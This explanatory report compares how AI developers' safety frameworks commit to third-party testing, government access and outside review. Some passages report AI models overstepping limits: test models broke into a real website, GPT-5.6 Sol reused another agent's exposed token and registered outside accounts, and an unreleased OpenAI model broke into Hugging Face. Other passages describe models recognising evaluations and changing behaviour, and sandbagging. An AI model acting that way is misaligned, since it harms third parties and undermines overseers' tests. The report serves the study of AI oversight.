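# What AI developers' safety frameworks promise about outside scrutiny: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared with the companies behind them

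## The companies, the documents and how to read a promise

A safety framework is a published policy on how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or automating attacks on a power grid. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework, as do Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and a few smaller companies. The companies write these documents themselves. Laws in California and the European Union now give legal force to parts of some of them, but much of the content is still the company's choice.

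The same company then usually runs the tests and decides whether its model has passed. Outsiders can check that judgement only as far as the company lets them test the model, read the results or review the process.

Most frameworks follow a pattern that METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes it. The company starts from a threat, such as a novice building a bioweapon. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, and tests its models against it. When a model reaches the threshold, the company has to restrict what users can get out of it and guard its weights more closely, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. If the company cannot do this well enough, it holds the model back.

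The passages that METR excerpts from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time on September 1, 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

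### From Seoul to twelve frameworks

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19 of that year. OpenAI adopted its own later that year. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories. Those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. All sixteen agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more companies (NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined just before the French summit.

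The commitments are voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

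Commitments to outside scrutiny were weak in these documents from early on. When METR first compared frameworks, in August 2024, all three companies in its sample expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. In the December 2025 edition, METR found "accountability" in all twelve frameworks and capability thresholds in only nine. But METR counts intentions to set up internal and external oversight as accountability, so a company that hopes to consult somebody one day can be counted alongside one that has bound itself to an audit. Readers can only tell them apart by checking the wording in the right version of each framework.

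### The versions in force

| Company | Group | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3, May 26, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Leading | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Leading | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Leading | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Second-tier | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 8, 2026 |
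| xAI | Second-tier | Risk Management Framework | Current in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Second-tier | Frontier Governance Framework | Current in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Second-tier | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Current in December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Second-tier | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Current in December 2025 |
| Cohere | Second-tier | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Current in December 2025 |
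| Magic | Second-tier | AGI Readiness Policy | Current in December 2025 |

For the last six companies METR's review of December 2025 fixes the title, and any of them may have revised its text since. (Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi have the other two of the twelve frameworks.)

The companies revise these documents often, so it matters which version one reads. Anthropic published four versions between February 24 and May 26, 2026. The first was a complete rewrite that introduced periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic's published assessments of the risk from its deployed models. The third added powers over outside review of those reports, which someone reading only the February version would miss. METR's comparison uses Anthropic's version 2.2, four versions before the current one.

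OpenAI's position is the least settled. The company has two documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation and says its practices go beyond current legal requirements. The newer Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of that approach to specific obligations under Californian and European rules, and its contents list includes a chapter on input from external experts.

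On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework's text dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing thresholds. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as work in progress. This may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework. In the meantime, Version 2 is the one to hold OpenAI to.

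Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, and an update to the same post announced version 3.1, which added a tier of capability levels meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new text covers a wider range of risks, including loss of control over a model, and introduces a report on the safety testing of the company's advanced models.

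METR's list gives a date of last update for only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If a missing date means that a framework had not been updated, as it seems to, the second-tier frameworks other than xAI's were still first editions at the end of 2025. Of those, only Meta's has certainly changed since.

### Who counts as second-tier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading developers. Second-tier developers are companies with a safety framework whose best models usually trail those three. The label describes how capable a company's models are at a given date, so one strong release can make it outdated. It doesn't reflect the quality of the framework or the size of the company. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are second-tier here, though all three earn far more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

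Meta and xAI train large general-purpose models that compete directly with the leaders' models, and they are much closer to the leaders than Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, or Magic, a start-up that works on coding models. The companies' frameworks reflect some of this gap. In METR's comparison, xAI's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons as well as loss of control, much the same risks as the leaders' frameworks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These harms are serious, but testing for them doesn't show whether a model would help someone start a pandemic.

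Trailing also affects what a company must do under the Seoul commitments, which apply only to "frontier" AI. The signatories define this as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a company a year behind may have no such model. It would still have to publish a framework, but the duties to test and to mitigate would not apply to any of its models.

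### Four kinds of scrutiny and five questions

Outsiders can scrutinise a developer in four ways:

- In a third-party test, an organisation other than the developer evaluates a model or its safeguards.
- A developer can share models or results with a government safety institute, a state body that evaluates advanced AI, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
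- A published assessment, such as the system card that reports a new model's tests and safeguards, lets anyone read what the company found.
- Outside review looks at the company more than the model: a compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework says, and an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough for the risk.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its policy over the first year. It reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In an outside compliance review, someone outside the company would look for such lapses and judge how much risk they posed.

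A promise of any of these can bind tightly or hardly at all. Five questions bring out the strength of a commitment.

1. Does the company write that it "will" do something, that it "aims to", or that it "may"? In the excerpts that METR gives, Amazon writes that once a model crosses a threshold "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". xAI outlines procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free to use none of them. A phrase like "as appropriate" can hollow out a "will" in much the same way.

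2. What triggers the promise? A duty that comes with every release is stronger than one that waits for a threshold, particularly when the company itself measures whether the model has reached it. Public release is a poor sole trigger, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months. Google DeepMind has dealt with part of this. Flynn and colleagues explain that it reviews a safety case before external launches when a model reaches a relevant critical level, and that it is extending the practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks METR lists as having no capability thresholds, would need some other trigger.

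3. Who picks the outsider? A company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, or fail to invite a harsh one back. Since version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic has needed approval for its choice of external reviewers from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of its board. This takes the decision out of management's hands, though it stays within Anthropic's own governance.

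4. What access does the outsider get? Someone who can only type prompts into the public product meets the company's filters first, and may never find out what the model underneath can do. Fuller access could mean a version without those filters, internal documents, or conversations with staff. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 allowed that safety testers might need adjusted safeguards, after the company had vetted them, but it called those plans non-binding. Time counts as well, since a tester with three days will find less than one with two months.

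5. What can the public read afterwards? Meta says that its Safety & Preparedness Reports will give evaluation results, the reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it is still working on. Anthropic published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that a fuller one exists inside. An outsider who may publish findings without the company's consent offers readers more than either.

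These answers do not add up to a score, because even a definite commitment ("will") means little if the condition that triggers it is never met. A company can also do more than it promised, so its practice needs checking alongside the text.

### Grading the Seoul clause on outsiders

Clause VIII of the Seoul commitments is a good first test of the questions because every signatory accepted it. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework, and "their adherence to that framework". The clause lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of external actors. Its scope is wide, covering testing, adequacy review and compliance review.

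Clause VIII firmly commits a company only to explaining how it involves outsiders. Because the clause includes the words "if at all", a company that involves none could comply by saying so in one sentence. No model release or capability threshold triggers the duty, and the company chooses the outsiders and their terms of access. The preceding clause calls for public transparency about clauses I to VI, but clause VIII does not specify who should receive the explanation or require that outsiders' findings be published.

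So the clause requires a company to explain what role outsiders play, but not to give them one. This still has some value, because a company that ignores the subject has broken its promise, and one that says it has no outside review gives its critics a definite statement to quote.

Other passages in the AGORA text come closer to allowing outside scrutiny. The signatories affirm a commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. This is the document's strongest promise of outside testing, but it includes no deadline, terms of access or duty to publish. Under clause I, risk assessments "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Under clause VII, companies "should" share details too sensitive for the public with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".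 A company could meet all of these commitments without any outsider testing its model before release.

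## Testing of models by third parties

The Seoul commitments do not specify the terms of outside tests. Developers and testers set these terms in contracts that the public rarely sees. However, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

### From trigger to publication

The developer decides whether a model needs third-party testing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the results and can ask for a "deep dive" to check them. This may be an evaluation by an outside organisation or a laboratory study of whether the model helps people do biological work, but it may also involve no outside organisation. If the automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the group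 can decide not to ask for further checks. Outsiders then have no chance to test the model for dangers that the automated tests missed.

The company then chooses a tester. OpenAI offers to pay all of its testers, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a paid tester still has a reason to want another contract. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 since July 8) states that the people who review Anthropic's Risk Reports should not be teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but it has no such rule for the organisations that test Anthropic's models.

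The company then supplies either a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) or, later, the version it means to release. An early checkpoint gives the tester more time, but the company may keep training the model afterwards, so the findings may not hold for the released version. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied both, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

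Testers also need more time than they used to. In many early evaluations, testers treated the model as a chatbot and prompted it the way a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Testing a model that works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, requires a realistic environment and a harness, the program that connects the model to those tools. A tester who spends the first week building these may have little time left for the tasks that matter.

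A tester's report should let readers judge the test as well as the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment needs to disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers need these details to interpret a low score, which can mean that the model is weak or that the tester gave it poor tools and too few attempts.

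OpenAI's contracts give the company most of the control over what testers publish. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their results for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve any publication in writing. Everything a tester finds by using a non-public model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester needs permission to tell readers what the contract allowed.

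A non-public model is any version that OpenAI has not released to the public when the tester wants to publish. Once GPT-5 was out, testers could run their tests on the released model and publish the results without OpenAI's approval. But OpenAI does not release the version that answers dangerous questions, so the results most likely to alarm people still need approval. Under another of the published excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

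OpenAI says it reviews third-party testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models) and the security firm Irregular. Readers cannot tell from the published reports whether OpenAI has rejected any others.

### Why testers want the safeguards off

A commercial model usually has two layers of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block dangerous questions or answers that the training doesn't stop. A tester using the ordinary interface measures the model's ability and both layers at once. If the tester asks how to grow a pathogen and gets no explanation, the result shows that the safeguards worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could have answered without them.

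Suppose a tester asks 100 hard questions about laboratory work. The public version refuses 90 of them and gets eight of the other ten right, for a score of 8 percent. A version that never refuses might get 80 right. The lower score reflects what an ordinary user can get out of the product, while the higher one reflects what someone could get by stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. OpenAI and Meta both set their thresholds with the higher score in mind.

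OpenAI's own evaluators aim to test a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using its most capable settings and the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to elicit them. An outsider with access only to the public interface therefore runs a weaker test than the company has already run, and the results can hardly contradict the company's.

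Access beyond the ordinary interface comes in steps:

- With the filters off, dangerous questions reach the model, but it may still refuse them because of its training.
- A helpful-only model answers any request, even a harmful one. The tester sees something close to the model's full ability.
- Access to the chain of thought lets the tester read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This can expose a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI gave several organisations this access for GPT-5.
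- Access to the model's internals covers the numbers it computes as it works. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts these as part of adequate access, along with the version that has the fewest safeguards.

Testers still need the ordinary interface to check whether the safeguards hold, because they have to attack them while they are on. OpenAI's outside testers in biosecurity and cybersecurity tested the model both with and without safeguards, and the difference between the results shows how much of the product's safety depends on them.

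Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user could turn the model into. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers can catch bad reasoning this way, but they depend on data that the company produced.

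OpenAI also uses expert panels. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, subject-matter experts tested their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These scores are experts' judgements about novices, so they complement a controlled study but do not replace one.

### What the frameworks promise

| Framework | Wording | Trigger for an outside test | Access promised to testers | What the public can read |
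|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Evaluations "internally and by external parties as appropriate" | Anthropic's judgement; results go into a Risk Report every 3–6 months | None stated | Evaluation results in the Risk Report, with redactions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties" | OpenAI decides that a deployment needs deeper testing | None stated | Scope and results of testing for major deployments, sometimes redacted |
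| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | None that binds | None stated | Details of risk assessments in system cards or other launch reports |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors" | A model nears a critical level; outside experts join "as needed" | None stated | No specific promise about outside tests |
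| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | "Where appropriate, we work with external experts" | Meta's judgement, including for red-teaming once a model reaches certain scores | No minimum, but Meta will report the access it gave | Preparedness report for each release, with redactions |

None of these promises guarantees an outside test of every major model before release, and in every case the company picks the tester.

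OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the firmest verb, saying that OpenAI "will" have third parties test its models if a suitable tester is available, the work is feasible and OpenAI judges that the deployment warrants deeper testing. Much the same conditions apply to its promise to have outsiders attack the safeguards, and OpenAI adds only that it "may" seek such tests in particular for models above the High threshold. Reaching the Critical threshold doesn't trigger an outside test either. The Safety Advisory Group keeps its discretion over deep dives for models that may be at or near that level, so the framework still left the decision on outside testing to OpenAI when the company placed Astra there in September 2026.

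OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is thirteen months newer, uses the weaker verb "may". It lists third-party evaluators as one kind of input among several, alongside commissioned research and discussions with internal experts. OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and possibly promised less because a regulator might enforce the text, though this is a guess. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to outside testing has to cite the older document.

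Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is worded more loosely than the Preparedness Framework. The phrase "Where appropriate, we may" contains two hedges. When a model reaches an alert threshold, an early warning that it may be close to a critical level, Google will assess it with "internal and external experts as needed". Google could meet this commitment using only its own staff if it judged that no one else was needed. In the overview, Google also promises to involve outside parties where "required", which probably refers to legal duties. If so, the promise adds nothing to what the law already demands.

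Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes no firmer commitment to outside testing, but it is better on disclosure. Meta will publish a preparedness report for each frontier model release that states what access it gave internal and external evaluators. Readers could then see whether a tester had a helpful-only model or just the product. Meta also points out that anyone can inspect a model whose weights it releases. This is the widest access possible, but outsiders don't get it for closed models, and for open ones they get it only after release, when Meta can no longer take the model back.

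Anthropic introduced the first safety framework, but it promises surprisingly little about third-party testing of its models. Its firmer promises concern outside review of its reports and procedures. It does promise that it "will maintain or improve on" a set of protections that includes bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. Because these outsiders aren't chosen evaluators with a fixed list of tasks, they may well find things that a contracted tester would miss. Anthropic also plans to build up its own red team until it finds more such weaknesses than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

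The second-tier developers other than Meta use even less binding wording. In its framework of December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) lists "third-party review" among the considerations in its approach to operational and societal risks but does not promise a test. In a later edition, dated June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) expects "significant changes" as its models improve. Microsoft's framework of February 2026 imposes no requirements on less capable models and leaves them to the company's general AI governance. Any outside testing under that framework would therefore depend on Microsoft first classing a model as highly capable.

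The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic with "commitments for third-party audits". It also finds that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The frameworks' wording on model tests supports this finding, since every promise in the table lets the company decide that a given model doesn't need outside testing.

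### What testers received in 2025

The companies differed more in what they did than in what they promised. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison covers one model per company and draws on published documents and the companies' own survey answers.

OpenAI named the most testers. For GPT-5 the institute lists nine:

- SecureBio tested biological risks.
- Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested attacks on networks and the discovery of security flaws.
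- METR looked at automated AI research, sabotage and whether the model could copy itself and evade control.
- Apollo Research tested for covert and deceptive behaviour.
- Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards.
- Microsoft's red team tested for a range of harms. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, so it is an outsider only in a loose sense.
- The British and American government institutes tested both dangerous abilities and safeguards.

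According to the comparison, UK AISI and Apollo Research had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and looked for signs that it might act against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind had civil society groups and commercial firms test Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. xAI reported outside tests of Grok 4, also without naming the testers. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

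The deepest access OpenAI gave any tester was to a helpful-only or base model, and xAI reported the same. Google DeepMind at most switched off the filters, so its testers still worked with a model trained to refuse. The entry for Anthropic describes early snapshots of the model but doesn't specify which safeguards were on.

The longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for Grok 4. Other testers may have had much less. Google DeepMind and xAI also limited the number of requests testers could make, though the limits were higher than those for customers.

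xAI reported giving testers the longest access and the least restricted model of the five companies, but this comes from its own survey answers. Because xAI named no testers, nobody outside the company can check the figures with them. OpenAI's shorter period of access is better evidence of outside scrutiny, because METR and others published reports that readers can compare with the company's account.

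xAI also reported that its outside tests finished before it deployed the model widely inside the company. OpenAI's finished afterwards, too late to warn of sabotage when staff first used the model widely on the company's own systems.

A developer that keeps a tester's questions could train its next model to answer them well. Google DeepMind and xAI reported that they did not log or keep test inputs and outputs, although some of Google DeepMind's testers agreed to share theirs. Anthropic gave its testers an interface that stores no content. OpenAI offered this on request, where technically feasible.

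Testers had less control over the reports. Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI showed testers its summary of their work so that they could correct errors, but it made the final decision on what went into the system card. Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a company review that could include redactions. The entry for Google DeepMind does not mention a right to publish.

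One company with no comparable framework reported freer terms than any of these. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that METR's list calls Zhipu AI, told the institute that its testers got a helpful-only model with no limit on requests and could publish without approval once the model was released. This is again the company's own account, and the tester it named belongs to a Chinese ministry, so it deserves limited weight. Still, the terms a tester gets depend on more than whether the company has published a framework.

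### Apollo's test of Muse Spark

Meta has since used an outside tester, Apollo Research, for Muse Spark, the model that succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026. Apollo found high evaluation awareness, meaning that the model tended to recognise when it was being tested. Meta did its own follow-up work and saw an effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations.

Evaluation awareness matters because a safety test is only useful if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test could act more cautiously than it otherwise would, or hide an ability. In its framework, Meta treats evaluation awareness as one ability and the habit of changing outputs during tests as another, and connects both to a scenario in which test results consistently fail to predict behaviour in use. Apollo's finding concerns evaluation awareness, while Meta's follow-up looked for changes in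 the model's outputs during tests.

The model's behaviour visibly changed in three of the 20 evaluations, or 15 percent. That is well short of "consistently", but it is enough to make a clean result on any single test less reassuring. How much it matters depends largely on which three were affected, because a change on a test for deception would be far more serious than one on a test of general helpfulness. The other 17 may also have been affected without a visible change, especially if the model's behaviour varies from run to run.

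Testers can investigate whether a model suspects it is being tested. The Future of Life Institute records that UK AISI used ablations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, altering key features of the test environment to see how much each one mattered. If a model behaves well only while some artificial-looking detail is present, the tester has reason to think the model recognised the test from that detail. Access to the chain of thought also helps, because a model may write there that it suspects a test, though it can suspect one without writing so.

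Apollo's finding also pointed to a possible weakness in the evidence Meta relied on to release Muse Spark, because a model that could recognise Apollo's evaluation could probably recognise many of Meta's own. Meta then did the follow-up itself, and a repeat by Apollo or another organisation would be more convincing. Meta's framework requires it to disclose any known issue that could stop its test results from applying in the real world, but it didn't require Meta to bring in Apollo.

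### When outside testing stops

Giving testers a model without safeguards creates risks, and two of OpenAI's testers encountered them in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) described both cases on August 4.

Irregular was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In one exercise, the name of the fictional target happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic security flaw, and used login details it found there. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise.

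UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and turned off the filters that block hacking requests. It didn't explain in its instructions what the models could and could not do online. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and also registered accounts with outside services. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

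Both testers stopped the evaluations involved. Irregular also told other developers about related incidents in the same test environment. Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations in July, as it reported in an August 31 post on improving its alignment and security work. It has since resumed them.

The pause was reasonable, because a test that breaks into a stranger's website does the kind of harm it is supposed to help prevent, and the testers had to repair their environments before going on. But Anthropic did not need a good reason. Under its policy, outside parties run evaluations "as appropriate", so it could suspend a whole category of outside testing without breaching the policy. OpenAI could do the same under "when available and feasible", and so could Google DeepMind and Meta under their own wording. Such wording would also let a company pause testing to avoid an awkward result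 before a launch. A stronger promise would still allow a pause for safety, but would require the company to announce it and to hold back any model that had missed its test.

After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it handles third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, how testers isolate and monitor their environments, and when testers must stop. Irregular is preparing a paper on running such tests safely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document that month and called third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI.

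Better isolation would hinder testers little, but tighter limits on lowered safeguards would hinder them much more, because without a model that answers dangerous questions they could only measure refusals. OpenAI will decide which requests for lowered safeguards to grant, and neither of its frameworks sets a minimum.

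## Sharing models and results with government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI run many of the same tests as private organisations, but a government can also act on what it learns by warning power grid operators, briefing its intelligence agencies or drafting a law. How much it can do depends on what the developer shares, which may be the model itself, the developer's own test results, notice that a model has reached a threshold, or information about models that only the developer's staff use.

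### What each kind of sharing allows

An institute that gets access to a model before release can choose and run its own tests. Some tests require secret knowledge that few people at an AI company have, such as the correct answers to questions about building a nuclear weapon. If the institute finds a problem, it can report it while the company still has time to fix it, but access alone doesn't give it the power to stop the release.

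Test results are easier to hand over than models, and officials can use the results to compare developers or challenge weak reasoning. But officials learn nothing from them about dangers the company didn't test for.

Notice of a threshold can be as short as an email, but it is more useful the earlier it comes, because officials need time to prepare. Information about a model's internal use covers the period before release, when outsiders have no product to examine.

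Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find unknown security flaws in January, lets its engineers use it from February and releases it in June. An institute that gets access in May has a few weeks for testing. Officials who wait for the system card learn of the ability on the same day as customers. Notice in January would give them five months to help defenders patch their systems, and they could learn from a report on internal use what the company had been doing with the model since February.

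### How narrow Google's trigger is

Google deals with governments in section 5.2 of its framework. If it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level that "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This sounds like notice of a threshold, but several conditions have to hold first:

- The model must have reached a critical level. The lower tier, which Google calls tracked capability levels, doesn't count, and neither do alert thresholds.
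- The risk must be unmitigated, so Google's safeguards must have failed to deal with it.
- The risk must be material and must concern public safety overall. Google judges both.
- Sharing must "facilitate safety of frontier AI", which Google presumably also judges.

Even when all these conditions hold, Google only "aims to" share information, which "may" include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality.

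If a model reaches Google's critical level for cyberattacks, Google can add safeguards, write a safety case, and sell the model once its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Section 5.2 doesn't then require Google to tell any government, because Google has decided that it has mitigated the risk, even though the model still has the ability that the threshold is meant to detect.

Google's other rules leave few cases in which the trigger could apply. Google releases a model at a critical level only once it has judged the remaining risk acceptable, so the trigger could apply only to released models whose safeguards turn out not to work and to models still inside the company. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google considers ordinary controls like background checks enough to prevent misuse by its own staff, so it could regard the hacking risk from an unreleased model as mitigated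 too.

When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it can also consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Google may not consider a risk material if it adds little to the risk a competitor has already created, even if officials would want to know about both models.

A narrow trigger has some merit. Details of a model's hacking abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, and some governments would be glad to use them. Officials might also stop reading the notices if they got one for every threshold. But Google could leave the technical details out, and a model reaching an alert threshold is already a natural time to send a notice.

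On access, Google goes no further than saying that it "may engage" outside actors, "including governments", where appropriate.

### Meta's report on internal use

Meta is more specific about models it uses internally. It "will" regularly assess whether they could cause a catastrophe and, "as appropriate, provide relevant authorities with a summary of these assessments". The document, which Meta calls an internal-use risk report, will draw mainly on monitoring and on evaluations matched to the ways internal use could go wrong.

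Meta commits much more firmly to making the assessments than to sending them. It doesn't name the authorities, give a timetable or say how long a summary must be. It does assign the job to its Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer.

Meta also promises expedited updates if it finds an "unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities" in the areas its framework covers. It doesn't say who would receive them, but the promise appears within the passage on the internal-use report, so they would probably go to the same authorities. AI models have been improving quickly for years. Because the increase must be unprecedented, a model that improved only as fast as earlier ones would not trigger an update, however dangerous it had become.

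Even so, neither Google nor Anthropic promises governments a report of this kind, which means a second-tier developer has promised governments more about internal use than two of the leaders have. Google will periodically assess the risk from a model that reaches its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly the ability to understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight. Those assessments will cover high-risk internal uses, but Google doesn't promise to share them with anyone outside the company.

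Meta also says that, for certain catastrophic risks, working out what could go wrong will "necessarily" involve government officials, because they have knowledge that others lack. Most of the information would flow from the government to the company, but the officials who take part would also learn what Meta is worried about.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the common minimum

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not promise governments access to models, private test results, or notice when a model reaches a threshold. Its one firm promise to policymakers concerns models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, draft policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share this work with policymakers. A health ministry might find the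 work very useful, but Anthropic decides what goes into it, and officials couldn't use it to check Anthropic's claims about a model.

Anthropic mostly publishes its assessments, so governments can read them along with everyone else. Its Risk Reports cover some internal models, including at least any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. This is more definite than Meta's "as appropriate".

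The published Risk Report is incomplete because Anthropic removes sensitive material, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety. At least 200 Anthropic employees get the unredacted version, but the policy gives no government a right to it. This is odd, because a security agency is about as well placed as any reader to handle the dangerous parts. Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents, so it may send authorities more than this policy requires.

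| What a government could get | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | No promise | "May engage" governments; no access specified | Work with "external experts" where appropriate |
| Test results | What Anthropic publishes | "May" share them if section 5.2 applies | What Meta publishes in its preparedness reports |
| Notice of a threshold | Public Risk Report every 3–6 months, with some updates in between | "Aims to" share, only for an "unmitigated and material risk" | Risk rating in the public preparedness report for a release |
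| Information on internal models | Public analysis within 30 days if the risk is significantly greater | Google's own assessments, with no promise to share them | Summary for authorities "as appropriate" |

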